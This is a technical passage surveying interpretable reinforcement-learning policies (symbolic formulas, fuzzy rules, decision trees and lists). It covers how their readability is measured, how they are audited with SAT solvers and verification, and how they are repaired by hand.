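Nobody seems to have shown a policy made entirely of readable rules that matches a deep network when playing from raw pixels. The successful rule policies for Atari games take lists of objects as input. Crafter, a survival game with many kinds of objects and goals, also lacks a comparable policy whose rules choose every move. Long memory is another gap. De Vries and colleagues gave their formulas two memory variables, and the fuzzy rules for the industrial benchmark used a fixed window of 30 readings. Neither approach has succeeded on a task where the agent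 must recall one of many earlier events after an unpredictable delay.

Mansour and colleagues add Go, chess and protein folding to the domains where only opaque systems are known to do well. They point out that these domains may have good readable policies that nobody has found. Nobody can yet tell how much of the performance gap in each domain comes from limits on what the policy language can express, and how much from the search failing to find good policies.

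## What makes a rule set readable

Comparisons of readable policies usually measure readability by counting parts such as symbols, rules, conditions or tree leaves. This method assumes that a shorter policy is easier to understand. Two of the formulas that Maes and colleagues found are a good test of this, because they are about equally short and both perform well, but only one comes with an explanation.

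### A perfect formula without an explanation

For balancing a bicycle, the search with lookahead and up to six symbols returned

1/(7 − θ̇′/ω̇′)

Here ω is the bicycle's lean angle and θ is the handlebar angle. A dot marks a rate of change, and a prime marks a value after one simulated step. The formula achieves a return of 0, the best possible.

A person with the simulator can work out which action the policy will take. There are nine possible actions, each combining one of three levels of handlebar torque with one of three positions for the rider's weight. For each action, the simulator gives the ratio q = θ̇′/ω̇′, the speed at which the handlebars turn divided by the speed at which the bicycle tips. A ratio of 5 scores 0.5, a ratio of 6.9 scores 10, and a ratio of 7.1 scores −10. The policy therefore takes the action with the largest ratio below 7, if any action has one.

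This describes the policy completely but does not explain why the bicycle stays up. The formula contains neither the lean of the bicycle nor the angle of the handlebars, only how fast both will be changing. Cyclists steer towards the side on which they are falling, and the formula may have a similar effect, but Maes and colleagues do not interpret it. It is also unclear whether the 7 matters to the physics or is just the largest constant in the grammar.

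With only five symbols, the search found another perfect policy:

(ω̇′ − d)/θ̇′

where d is how far the rider shifts their weight. For actions with d = 0, this score is simply 1/q, so a ratio of 1 scores 1 and a ratio of 6 scores 0.17. Under the six-symbol formula, the same two actions score 0.17 and 1. Both formulas balance the bicycle perfectly, yet they rank these actions in opposite orders. An explanation of one formula would also have to leave room for the other.

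The best formula for the HIV task is just as short, at five symbols:

√E′/ln(T₁′)

Maes and colleagues could relate this formula to immunology, with E as the immune response and T₁ as the supply of healthy cells for the virus to infect. One can also calculate how much each variable affects the score. In the state where the test begins, T₁ is 163,573 cells per millilitre, and its natural logarithm is 12.0. A 1% rise in E then raises the score by 0.5%, while a 1% rise in T₁ lowers it by 0.083%, so the score is six times as sensitive to the immune response as to the supply of healthy cells.

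A doctor might object to the formula because it gives a higher score to a patient with fewer healthy cells of this type, and HIV does its damage by destroying these cells. Whether or not the objection is right, a doctor can raise it because doctors already think about both variables. Few people know as much about the ratio between the turning of handlebars and the tipping of a bicycle.

The bicycle formula counts as interpretable by description length, but this measures only the length of the policy and not how long it would take to explain why the policy works. Maes and colleagues list 24 best formulas and explain how two of them work, one for the HIV task and one for the sliding point.

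### Words that match their sets

Fuzzy rules offer readers words such as "slow" and "far to the right". The words help only if the sets behind them behave as a reader expects. Designers of readable fuzzy systems therefore usually want more than a small number of rules:

- The sets for one feature should differ enough for a reader to tell "slow" from "medium".
- Together, the sets should cover the feature's whole range, so that every value fits at least one of them reasonably well.
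- Each feature should have only a few sets, such as three or five.
- All the rules should use the same sets, so that "slow" means the same thing everywhere.
- Each label should match its set. For example, "slow" should not apply to higher speeds than "medium".

It is hard to choose fuzzy sets that are distinct and also cover the range well. If two bell curves have the same width and their centres are k widths apart, they cross at the grade exp(−k²/8). When the centres are one width apart, the curves cross at 0.88, so a speed halfway between them is almost fully "slow" and almost fully "medium". At four widths apart, they cross at 0.14, and a speed in the middle hardly fits either word. A common compromise is to have the curves cross at 0.5, which puts the centres about 2.35 widths apart.

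The Gaussian rules that Hein and colleagues learned for mountain car meet some of these requirements. Ishihara's four rules for following a car, whose words are defined by neural networks, meet a different selection:

| Requirement | Hein and colleagues | Ishihara |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sets | Not for position, where the two centres nearly coincide | Not guaranteed |
| Coverage | Only formally, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero | Not guaranteed |
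| Few sets per feature | Yes, two | Yes, two |
| Same sets in all rules | No, each rule has its own | Yes |
| Labels that match | No labels | Labels, but nothing makes the networks match them |

Hein and colleagues plot their rules, with a marker for the current state and a shaded area for each membership. They infer from the nearly equal centres that the car's position has little influence. But its influence also depends on the widths, so a reader has to compare the whole curves. If two curves have the same centre and width, they cancel in the weighted average and position has no influence. If they share a centre but have widths of 1 and 2, a position two units from the centre has grades of 0.14 and 0.61, so the wider condition outweighs the narrower one by 4.5 to 1. The learned policy does respond to position, as its early turn on the left-hand slope shows.

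Such rules are hard to label in words afterwards. Suppose a set for the pole's angle has its centre at 0.3. The natural label, "leaning right", would be inaccurate because membership falls beyond 0.3, so a pole at 0.6 would count as leaning right less than a pole at 0.3. "Leaning right by about 0.3" describes the set accurately but would mislead a reader about the rule, which can still control the action at larger angles, just as the rule for velocities "around 1" did at a velocity of 5.

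The lack of shared sets matters more as the number of rules grows. The four rules for swinging up the pole use 16 sets, one for each rule and feature. Three shared sets per feature would reduce the total to 12, and a reader would have to learn each word only once. With 100 rules, sharing would reduce the total from 400 to 12. The drawback is that the search could no longer place each rule's sets wherever they raise the return most.

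Hein and colleagues designed the method and knew the mountain-car task well, so their ability to follow their own policy is weak evidence of how well a plant operator would manage.

### What happens when people read policies

Few researchers have tested readability on people, and not all of those tests used policies. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network. For each policy, participants worked out which action it would take in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable they found it.

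Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The order of the times was very consistent from person to person. Silva and colleagues compared the times using a statistic that can reach at most 30 with 15 people and three policies. Its value was 26, so most participants must have been slowest with the network.

Silva and colleagues simplified the network before testing by removing its activation functions and limiting its weights to two possible values. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up on it, so the real difference is probably larger than the measured one. However, the published tests cover ratings and times, not whether answers were correct, so a policy that people read quickly but wrongly could have done well.

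The tree and the list that people rated were also simplified versions of the policies that Silva and colleagues had trained. During training, each node compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold and blends the results of its two branches. To make the policies readable, Silva and colleagues kept only the feature with the largest weight at each node and replaced the blend with a yes-or-no choice. This often lowered the score. In cart-pole, the tree still scored 499.5 out of 500, but the list fell from 500 to 414. On the lunar lander, the tree fell from 97.9 to −88 and the list from 84.5 to −78.4.

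Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran a larger study, in which 50 people read a decision tree that imitates a neural network's policy for the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants inferred the tree's action in four states, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, their response times and their trust in the tree, rated on a five-point scale. The study had no other policy for comparison, so it cannot show that trees are easier to read than other kinds of policy.

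The study's published materials are also inconsistent. The printed tree starts with a test on feature 13, but the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The printed tree shows only the top three levels of the tree whose game scores Qian and colleagues report. The 16 features come from an image network and have no names, so even a perfect result would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds.

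*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) extracted logical rules from individual neurons of a driving network and showed them to participants next to the camera image. Participants chose between two steering angles or answered that they were not sure, and they could tick a box if the rules did not help. The paper calls this a minimal experiment and recommends more rigorous ones. Anyone who can drive might pick the right angle from the image alone, so correct answers are weak evidence that the rules helped unless another group sees only the image. The rules also describe only parts of the network that chooses the steering angle and do not choose it themselves.

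In *STL* (2023), participants, some with no experience of formal logic, used specifications written in signal temporal logic to judge whether a robot's plan was valid. This logic expresses requirements on how something moves over time, for example "stay at least a metre from the wall until you reach the door". The subtitle, "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", suggests that the task was harder than expected. The paper also criticises research on formal specifications for often claiming interpretability but stopping once a program has constructed the formulas. A specification differs from a policy, however, because it restricts how the robot may behave but leaves the choice of action open.

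None of these four studies tested fuzzy policies or first-order rules as policies. The closest test for algebraic formulas is the multiple-choice one in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*.

### Timing a program instead of a person

User studies are expensive, and their results apply to particular users and tasks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, therefore looked for measures that need no participants. Following Lipton, they distinguish between working out a single action and reading the whole policy. They estimate the effort of the first from the time a program takes to choose an action, and the effort of the second from the program's size in bytes. The two efforts can differ a lot for a large decision tree, because choosing an action follows only one path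 through it.

Kohler and colleagues started with trained networks for 16 tasks and distilled them into 15 kinds of smaller policy:

- a linear policy, which gives each action a weighted sum of the features as its score
- decision trees in five sizes
- oblique decision trees in five sizes, which test weighted sums instead of single features
- small neural networks in four sizes

They compared several ways of training a small policy to imitate a network. In the simplest, the small policy learns from the states the network visits. In DAgger, the small policy acts by itself, and the network supplies the right action for each state it reaches. DAgger worked better, probably because the small policy also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Repeating the training many times produced about 40,000 policies. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated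 robots, and 400 for Atari games.

The speed of a program depends on how someone has written it, since one line of code can call a library that does thousands of multiplications very quickly. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python that carries out one operation after another. They call this "unfolding". Their example is a linear policy for mountain car with position p and velocity v:

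| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| No push | −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 |

With the car at −0.5 and moving right at 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right.

Before unfolding, policies of the same kind had almost the same measurements whatever their size, even though size affects how easily people understand a model. Unfolding made the measurements reflect size. Trees were easier to read than neural networks when measured by time, but a neural network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size in bytes. This last result agrees with Lipton's argument about compact networks.

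Kohler and colleagues found that no single kind of policy gave the best balance between readability and return on every task. A small neural network did best on the lunar lander, while a tree did best in the Atari game Pong. Simplifying the lunar lander policies did not reduce their return, up to a point. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. In Seaquest, which has 180 features, none of the small policies reached the target score.

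Kohler and colleagues also fitted a model to predict how readable a good policy for a task would be. The number of features accounted for 81% of the importance in predicting time and 36% in predicting size. Some of this effect is automatic, because linear policies, oblique trees and neural networks generally use every feature in their sums, so more features mean more calculation. The percentages are also rough, because there were only 16 tasks.

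As another check, Kohler and colleagues timed how long a solver took to prove that a small neural network never takes certain actions in a certain range of states. The solver took longer on networks that their measures rated as less readable. They tested only neural networks here because trees need different software, and the times would not be comparable.

The measures broadly agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations. But those studies mostly concerned models that classify data, and Kohler and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the programs they timed. A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while most people find the multiplication harder. Shortening the name "pole_angle" to "x" also makes a program smaller, so it counts as more readable.

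Both measures also apply to a program as written, not to the simplest way of writing it. In the mountain-car example, "no push" wins only when the car is already moving right at some speed. Otherwise the policy compares left with right, and subtracting one score from the other shows that it pushes right when

v > 0.044p + 0.013

At the centre of the valley, near p = −0.5, the threshold is close to zero, so the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. At p = −1 the threshold is −0.031, so the policy pushes right even while the car is still rolling slowly left. Hein and colleagues saw the same early turn in their fuzzy rules. The turn is obvious from the single inequality but hard to see in the three scores.

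Kohler and colleagues did not test fuzzy or logical rules, and neither fits their method well. Every fuzzy rule contributes to the action, so the program must evaluate them all. A two-rule policy for balancing the pole needs eight bell curves, but the equivalent formula needs only a weighted sum and two S-shaped functions, so the same policy would receive two different measurements. A first-order rule is a bigger problem because the program must try it on every combination of objects. Written out in full, a rule for clearing 300 blocks is much longer than the same rule for three, although a person reads the same line in both cases. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that a program with loops can change in size from one step to the next, and that their method would need further work to handle this.

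### Four scores for a lunar lander

A linear policy from Qian and colleagues is a borderline case. It lands a simulated spacecraft on a pad, and unlike their tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* it uses features with physical meanings. These are the sideways position x, the height y, the two velocities, the tilt, the speed of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. Each action has a score made up of eight weighted features and a constant, and the policy takes the action with the highest score:

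| Action | Constant | x | y | Sideways velocity | Vertical velocity | Tilt | Rotation | Left leg | Right leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.137 | 3.54 | 6.66 | −3.27 | 37.1 | −4.07 | −3.52 | 6.20 | 4.52 |
| Fire left engine | 0.318 | 11.5 | 5.51 | 18.3 | 14.7 | −41.9 | −32.9 | −0.354 | −2.54 |
| Fire main engine | −3.41 | −4.62 | −11.5 | 5.91 | −61.9 | 3.86 | −7.75 | −1.32 | −0.984 |
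| Fire right engine | 2.95 | −10.4 | −0.643 | −20.9 | 10.1 | 42.1 | 44.2 | −4.53 | −0.994 |

The policy keeps 99.1% of the return of the network it imitates. Qian and colleagues also tried a shorter version with nine numbers, which computes a single value and rounds it to the number of an action. It crashed the lander, with a return of −258% of the network's. This version makes little sense because of how the actions are numbered. "Do nothing" is 0, "fire left engine" is 1 and "fire main engine" is 2, so a value halfway between doing nothing and firing the main engine fires the left engine.

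Working out one action from the table takes up to 32 multiplications, and a small arithmetic error can change the chosen action. In one state that Qian and colleagues work through, the left engine has the highest score at 0.82, followed by the right engine at 0.62 and the main engine at 0.50, but one term in these sums is as large as 12.7.

Some of the policy's structure is easy to see. The side engines have almost exactly opposite weights for tilt, so the policy uses them to turn the lander upright. One can also compare the main engine with doing nothing. For a level lander directly above the pad, with no sideways movement or rotation and its legs in the air, the main engine has the higher score when

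vertical velocity < −0.036 − 0.183y

At a height of 1, the lander would have to be sinking faster than 0.22, and just above the ground it would have to be sinking faster than 0.04. This looks like a sensible braking rule that allows the lander to fall faster when it is higher up.

However, the rule is wrong because it leaves out the side engines. At a height of 1 and a sinking speed of 0.22, doing nothing scores −1.37 and the main engine −1.29, but the left engine scores 2.59. The policy fires the left engine even though the lander is level, and switches to the main engine only at a sinking speed of about 0.27. Lower down, at a height of 0.3 and a sinking speed of 0.06, the right engine has the highest score. The numbers are all in the table and the features all have names, but a reader has to compare all four scores to notice when the side engines fire.

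## Why a readable rule set can be hard to audit

Reading a policy can uncover a fault that testing has missed. Hein and colleagues found one in a two-rule fuzzy policy for balancing a pole on a cart, which had earned high returns from all the test states. Plotting its rules showed that when the cart stands still at position 2.3 with the pole upright, the policy pushes it further out. The track ends at 2.4, so the run fails. Every training run had started within 0.5 of the centre, so handling the edge well would have done little to improve a policy's score during the search. They suggest adding such states to the tests.

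The policy had only two rules and four features, and its readers had designed the method, yet the rules alone do not reveal the fault. Because the two rules mirror each other, the policy reduces to a weighted sum passed through S-shaped functions. When the cart is motionless and the pole is upright, the policy therefore pushes in the same direction at every position right of the centre. Close to the centre, pushing outwards makes sense because it tips the pole inwards, and the cart can then follow the pole back. The classical LQR controller does the same, and its weight of 2.8 for position would give an outward push of 6.4 at position 2.3. The push is dangerous there because only 0.1 of track remains for the manoeuvre. To see this, a reader has to know the length of the track and how the pole responds to a push, neither of which appears in the rules.

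### Rules that act far from their centres

Because only the ratio between firing strengths matters, a fuzzy rule can control the action in states that its words do not describe. Take a policy with one feature, a velocity s, and two Gaussian rules of different widths:

A: IF s is around −1 (width 0.5) THEN push −1
B: IF s is around 1 (width 1) THEN push 1

Most readers would expect this policy to push left at negative velocities and right at positive ones. The firing strengths are

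A: exp(−2(s + 1)²)
B: exp(−(s − 1)²/2)

Rule A is the stronger one only when s is less than half as far from −1 as it is from 1, which means between −3 and −1/3. The weighted average simplifies to

action = tanh((3s + 1)(s + 3)/4)

| Velocity | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.99 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

At a velocity of −4, the policy pushes right at almost full strength. Both rules barely fire there, but B fires about 245 times as strongly as A because B's bell curve is wider. Tests limited to velocities between −2 and 2 would not show the reversal.

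When two rules differ in width, the wider one always dominates far enough out in either direction. This cannot happen in the mirrored two-rule policy for balancing, because its rules have equal widths. It can happen in the four-rule policy for swinging up the pole, whose rules form two mirrored pairs, each with its own widths. The task sets no limit on the cart's position, so the cart can move far enough from the centre for the pair with the wider position sets to dominate.

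A designer can also prevent the reversal by using a fuzzy set whose membership stays at 1 on its far side. If rule A fired fully at every velocity below −1, the action at −4 would be −1.00. A plot makes the problem obvious when there is only one feature, but with four features the boundary between two rules is a curved surface in four dimensions, and a reader who plots one feature at a time can easily miss the problem.

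### Order, conflicts and gaps

Crisp rules avoid the averaging, but a reader still has to work out how they interact. In a decision list, a rule applies only when no rule above it matches, so some rules may never take effect. The evolved mountain-car list of Shahnazari and colleagues contains one such rule.

If the rules have no order, two of them may apply in the same state and recommend different actions. To prevent this, the two rules must require different values of the same feature, or some fact about the task must keep their conditions from holding together. Short rules test few features, so they conflict more easily. The usual measures of readability give short rules better scores, so they indirectly favor rule sets that are more prone to conflicts.

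In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) counted such conflicts in rule sets that standard programs had learned from public data. These sets classify cases rather than control anything, but their rules have the same form as a policy's. The sets learned by a program called Orange had 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules with different conclusions could apply to the same case. For another program, Boomer, the share was 99%. Boomer deliberately combines many rules to make accurate predictions, so conflicts are part of its design, as they are in policies that add up weighted logical rules. A reader can therefore learn little about the outcome from one rule alone.

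Gaps are harder to find than conflicts. Consider three rules for following a car:

IF the gap is short AND the car ahead is braking THEN brake
IF the gap is long AND the road is wet THEN slow down
IF the car ahead is not braking AND the road is dry THEN keep the speed

No two of these rules can apply at once, because any two require opposite values of one feature. Each rule covers two of the eight possible states, so two states have no rule. In one, the gap is short, the road is wet, and the car ahead is not braking. In the other, the gap is long, the road is dry, and the car ahead is braking.

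Eight states are easy to check, but the 26 logical inputs that Kimura and colleagues used for text games have about 67 million combinations, though many of these cannot occur. A default action makes the rule set formally complete, but it then determines what the policy does in every state that the rules do not mention.

A program can check for conflicts by taking the rules two at a time, but it has to consider them all together to find a gap, which is a state that no rule covers. Siala and colleagues check for gaps with a SAT solver, which looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of constraints. Each rule contributes the constraint that at least one of its conditions is false, so any solution is a gap.

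Any satisfiability problem can be written as a rule set whose uncovered states are the problem's solutions, so finding gaps is as hard as satisfiability. For yes-or-no features, deciding whether some state is uncovered is NP-complete, and deciding whether the rules cover every state is coNP-complete. Naming an uncovered state proves there is a gap and is quick to check, but no known kind of proof that there are no gaps is always short. Both problems become this hard once rules can have three conditions, while a computer can solve them quickly if every rule has at most two.

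Whether a rule set has gaps or conflicts also depends on which states are possible. Siala and colleagues add this background knowledge as extra constraints, for example that a weight above 90 is also above 85. They admit that users may overlook some constraints, and the solver may then report gaps and conflicts that cannot occur.

### Finding the reasons for one action

An auditor may want to know which features were responsible for a particular action. One precise answer is a sufficient set, a set of features whose current values guarantee the action whatever values the other features take. Under the three rules above, the car brakes if the gap is short, the car ahead is braking and the road is wet. The gap and the car ahead's braking form a sufficient set, since the car would also brake on a dry road. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

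In 2020 Barceló and colleagues proposed measuring how interpretable a type of model is by how much computation it takes to explain its decisions. By this measure, decision trees do better than neural networks with several layers, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, note. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, compared trees with rule sets and decision lists, for yes-or-no features and two possible outcomes. "Fast" below means in time polynomial in the size of the model:

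| What the auditor wants | Decision tree | Rule set or decision list |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal sufficient set | Fast | coNP-hard |
| The smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| The smallest change that would alter the outcome | Fast | NP-hard |

The results for rules hold even if each rule is limited to a fixed number of conditions, so keeping rules short does not solve the problem. The problem remains because any method that finds minimal sufficient sets also determines whether the rules have a gap. Suppose every rule leads to braking, and the default is to drive on. If the rules cover every state, the policy always brakes, and the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one.

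Some of these questions are manageable when the answer involves only a few features. For example, a program can check whether changing one or two of 26 features would alter the action by running the policy at most 351 times.

Rewriting a rule set as a tree may just replace one auditing difficulty with another, because the tree can be much larger. Suppose ten rules each have two conditions, all on different features, and all lead to braking, while the default is to drive on. In 1,024 states, exactly one condition of each rule fails, so the policy drives on. A tree needs a separate leaf for each of these states, because a leaf containing two of them would also contain a state in which both conditions of some rule hold and the policy should brake.

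Decision trees have no conflicts or gaps, but the path to a leaf may include conditions that played no part in the decision, which would mislead a reader who takes the whole path as the reason for an action. For example, a test's two branches may lead to the same outcome. Siala and colleagues checked classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used software library. All 175 trees for which the check finished within an hour contained conditions that could be removed without changing any classification. On average, these made up a third of a tree's conditions.

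They also proved that if a rule set has no conflicts and no redundant conditions, and each condition requires a feature to have a certain value, then the conditions of the rule that applies are a minimal sufficient set. A reader can therefore trust the text of that rule. Designers could aim for rule sets of this kind, although the programs that Siala and colleagues tested do not reliably produce them.

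These hardness results concern the worst case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that explaining decision lists is computationally hard, but found that SAT solvers work very efficiently on lists from practical settings and can usually find every explanation. Auditing lists of this size by computer is realistic, but a person would have to solve the same problem by hand.

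### What the rules leave out

Even a complete audit of the rules would miss errors in how their conditions are computed. In the logical policies of Delfosse and colleagues, a condition such as "closeby" depends on an object detector, which finds the objects, and on another function, which turns the distance between them into a probability that they are close. In one of their illustrations, the probability is 0.8 that one object is the agent, 0.6 that another is an enemy and 0.3 that the two are close. A proof that the agent always jumps when an enemy is close would not cover an enemy that the detector missed.

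Learned predicate definitions, like those in GRAIL, add the risk that a predicate no longer means what its name suggests. Delfosse and colleagues criticise earlier methods for inventing predicates without any stated meaning, such as pred1 and pred4 in the stacking policy of Jiang and Luo. A reader can work out what these predicates mean from their clauses, but must do so before judging any rule that uses them.

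A missing feature is harder to notice than a badly defined one. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the player has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list of features omits the oxygen bar, the agent cannot learn to use it. Every rule in such a policy could look sensible, because the fault would be a missing rule. Their method removes features that stay constant, which cuts the list for *Seaquest* from 172 to 54. If a removed feature did vary, the policy could not react to it.

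Formulas with lookahead, such as the one for the bicycle, leave out the simulator they depend on. If the simulator is a learned world model, its errors become part of the policy too.

Some behaviour is not written in any rule because it appears only when the rules interact, as balancing does in the swing-up policy, or only over many steps. Most safety requirements are about sequences of steps. An auditor cannot check "never leave the track", for example, by asking whether each push is reasonable. The outward push at position 2.3 resembles the pushes that keep the pole up elsewhere, and it is a mistake only because of the steps that follow.

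The number of possible rule sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. If any of five crisp rules can apply at each step, 20 steps allow about 95 trillion sequences. The dynamics of the system exclude most of these, but a reader cannot tell which ones from the rules alone.

### Asking a solver

Solvers can check properties that a reader cannot. In a typical query, described by Kohler and colleagues in their 2025 study of distilled policies, the auditor gives a range of states and a range of actions, and the solver looks for a state in the first range where the policy takes an action in the second. For a lunar lander, one might ask whether the policy ever thrusts towards the ground when the craft is already low. If the solver finds such a state, the lander may crash, while a proof that none exists rules out that mistake. If asked whether the two-rule policy above ever pushes right at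 a velocity below −1, the solver would find the reversal at once, with −4 as one possible answer.

The auditor still has to think of the query. Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem, and they used 500 random ones per task instead. Random queries were enough for their timing comparison but would not be enough for an audit.

Fuzzy policies need to be translated before a solver can check them, because solvers work best with simple arithmetic. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes how Arnett and colleagues converted a fuzzy controller into piecewise polynomials, with a separate polynomial for each region of the inputs. A solver then proved a property related to stability. The group later verified a fuzzy system that steers a drone within a safety corridor.

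The turbofan work shows the size of rule base that might suit a solver. Its tree uses 333 rules and 13 inputs to estimate how long an aircraft engine will last. The membership functions consist of straight lines and the conclusions are plain numbers, so the tree can be translated for a solver without approximation. The solver could then try to prove, for example, that the rules cover every input and that the estimates stay within their limits. Nobody ran a solver on the tree, and the paper does not claim to have proved any of these properties.

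The Gaussian rules of Hein and colleagues contain exponentials, so they do not fit this scheme directly. With only two rules, comparing logarithms avoids the exponentials, which is why the direction of the push in the example depends on the polynomial (3s + 1)(s + 3). With three or more rules whose outputs are averaged, the exponentials generally remain, and a solver needs an approximation or a more powerful method.

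### Proving stability

These queries about single actions cannot prove that a controller is stable, meaning roughly that it brings the system back to rest after a disturbance. Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. Hein and colleagues note that stability is the central property in classical control, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the return without explicitly considering stability. In the plants they describe, expert-designed controllers at the lower level guarantee safety and stability, and the learned policy makes decisions at the level above.

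A stability proof needs equations for the plant as well as the policy, and many industrial plants have no available equations. One could use a learned world model instead, but a policy proven safe in a faulty model may still fail on the real plant.

Even with exact equations, the solver has to reason about how the system behaves over many time steps. *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2015) uses solvers for the related task of constructing a controller. It identifies a key difficulty in having to write out the system's dynamics step by step in the problem, and warns that this can make the solver's answers too conservative. An alternative is to find a region of safe states that the system never leaves in a single step. A system that starts inside the region then stays there for any number of steps, so one query about a single step is enough. Somebody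 still has to find such a region, and the largest one may have a complicated shape.

### Repairing a policy by hand

Once an audit finds a fault, a readable policy may allow a direct repair. The clearest case is again *Seaquest*. Its manual says the player should rescue as many divers as possible, but the game rewards shooting enemies and gives no reward for bringing divers to the surface. The 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues produced a 32-node program that mostly ignored the divers. Kohler and colleagues then added one line at the top that sends the submarine up whenever the first diver's horizontal position is above zero. The share of games in which the program rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

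The new line required no retraining and had a large effect. But it comes first, so it overrides the rest of the program whenever its condition holds, even if an enemy is directly above. The 98.5% figure measures rescues, not whether the line creates new dangers. Kohler and colleagues also knew from the manual what the policy ought to do, which they could not have learned from the program or the reward.

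Kohler and colleagues made a second repair in *Pong*, where one of the policy's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. This worked in the normal game because the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, with a correlation of 99.9%. But the policy fails against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. Replacing the paddle's height with the ball's removed the weakness and did no harm in the normal game. Earlier research had already identified this false clue in *Pong* policies, so the team knew to check for it.

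Both repairs were to tree programs, where an edit affects only the states that reach the changed line. But an edit to a fuzzy rule can change the action in any state. Suppose an engineer notices that the two-rule policy pushes the wrong way at a velocity of −4 and widens rule A from 0.5 to 1, the same width as rule B. The action becomes tanh(s), which is −1.00 at −4, as intended. However, rule A now also outweighs rule B between −1/3 and 0. At −0.2, a push of 0.27 to the right becomes a push of 0.20 to the left.
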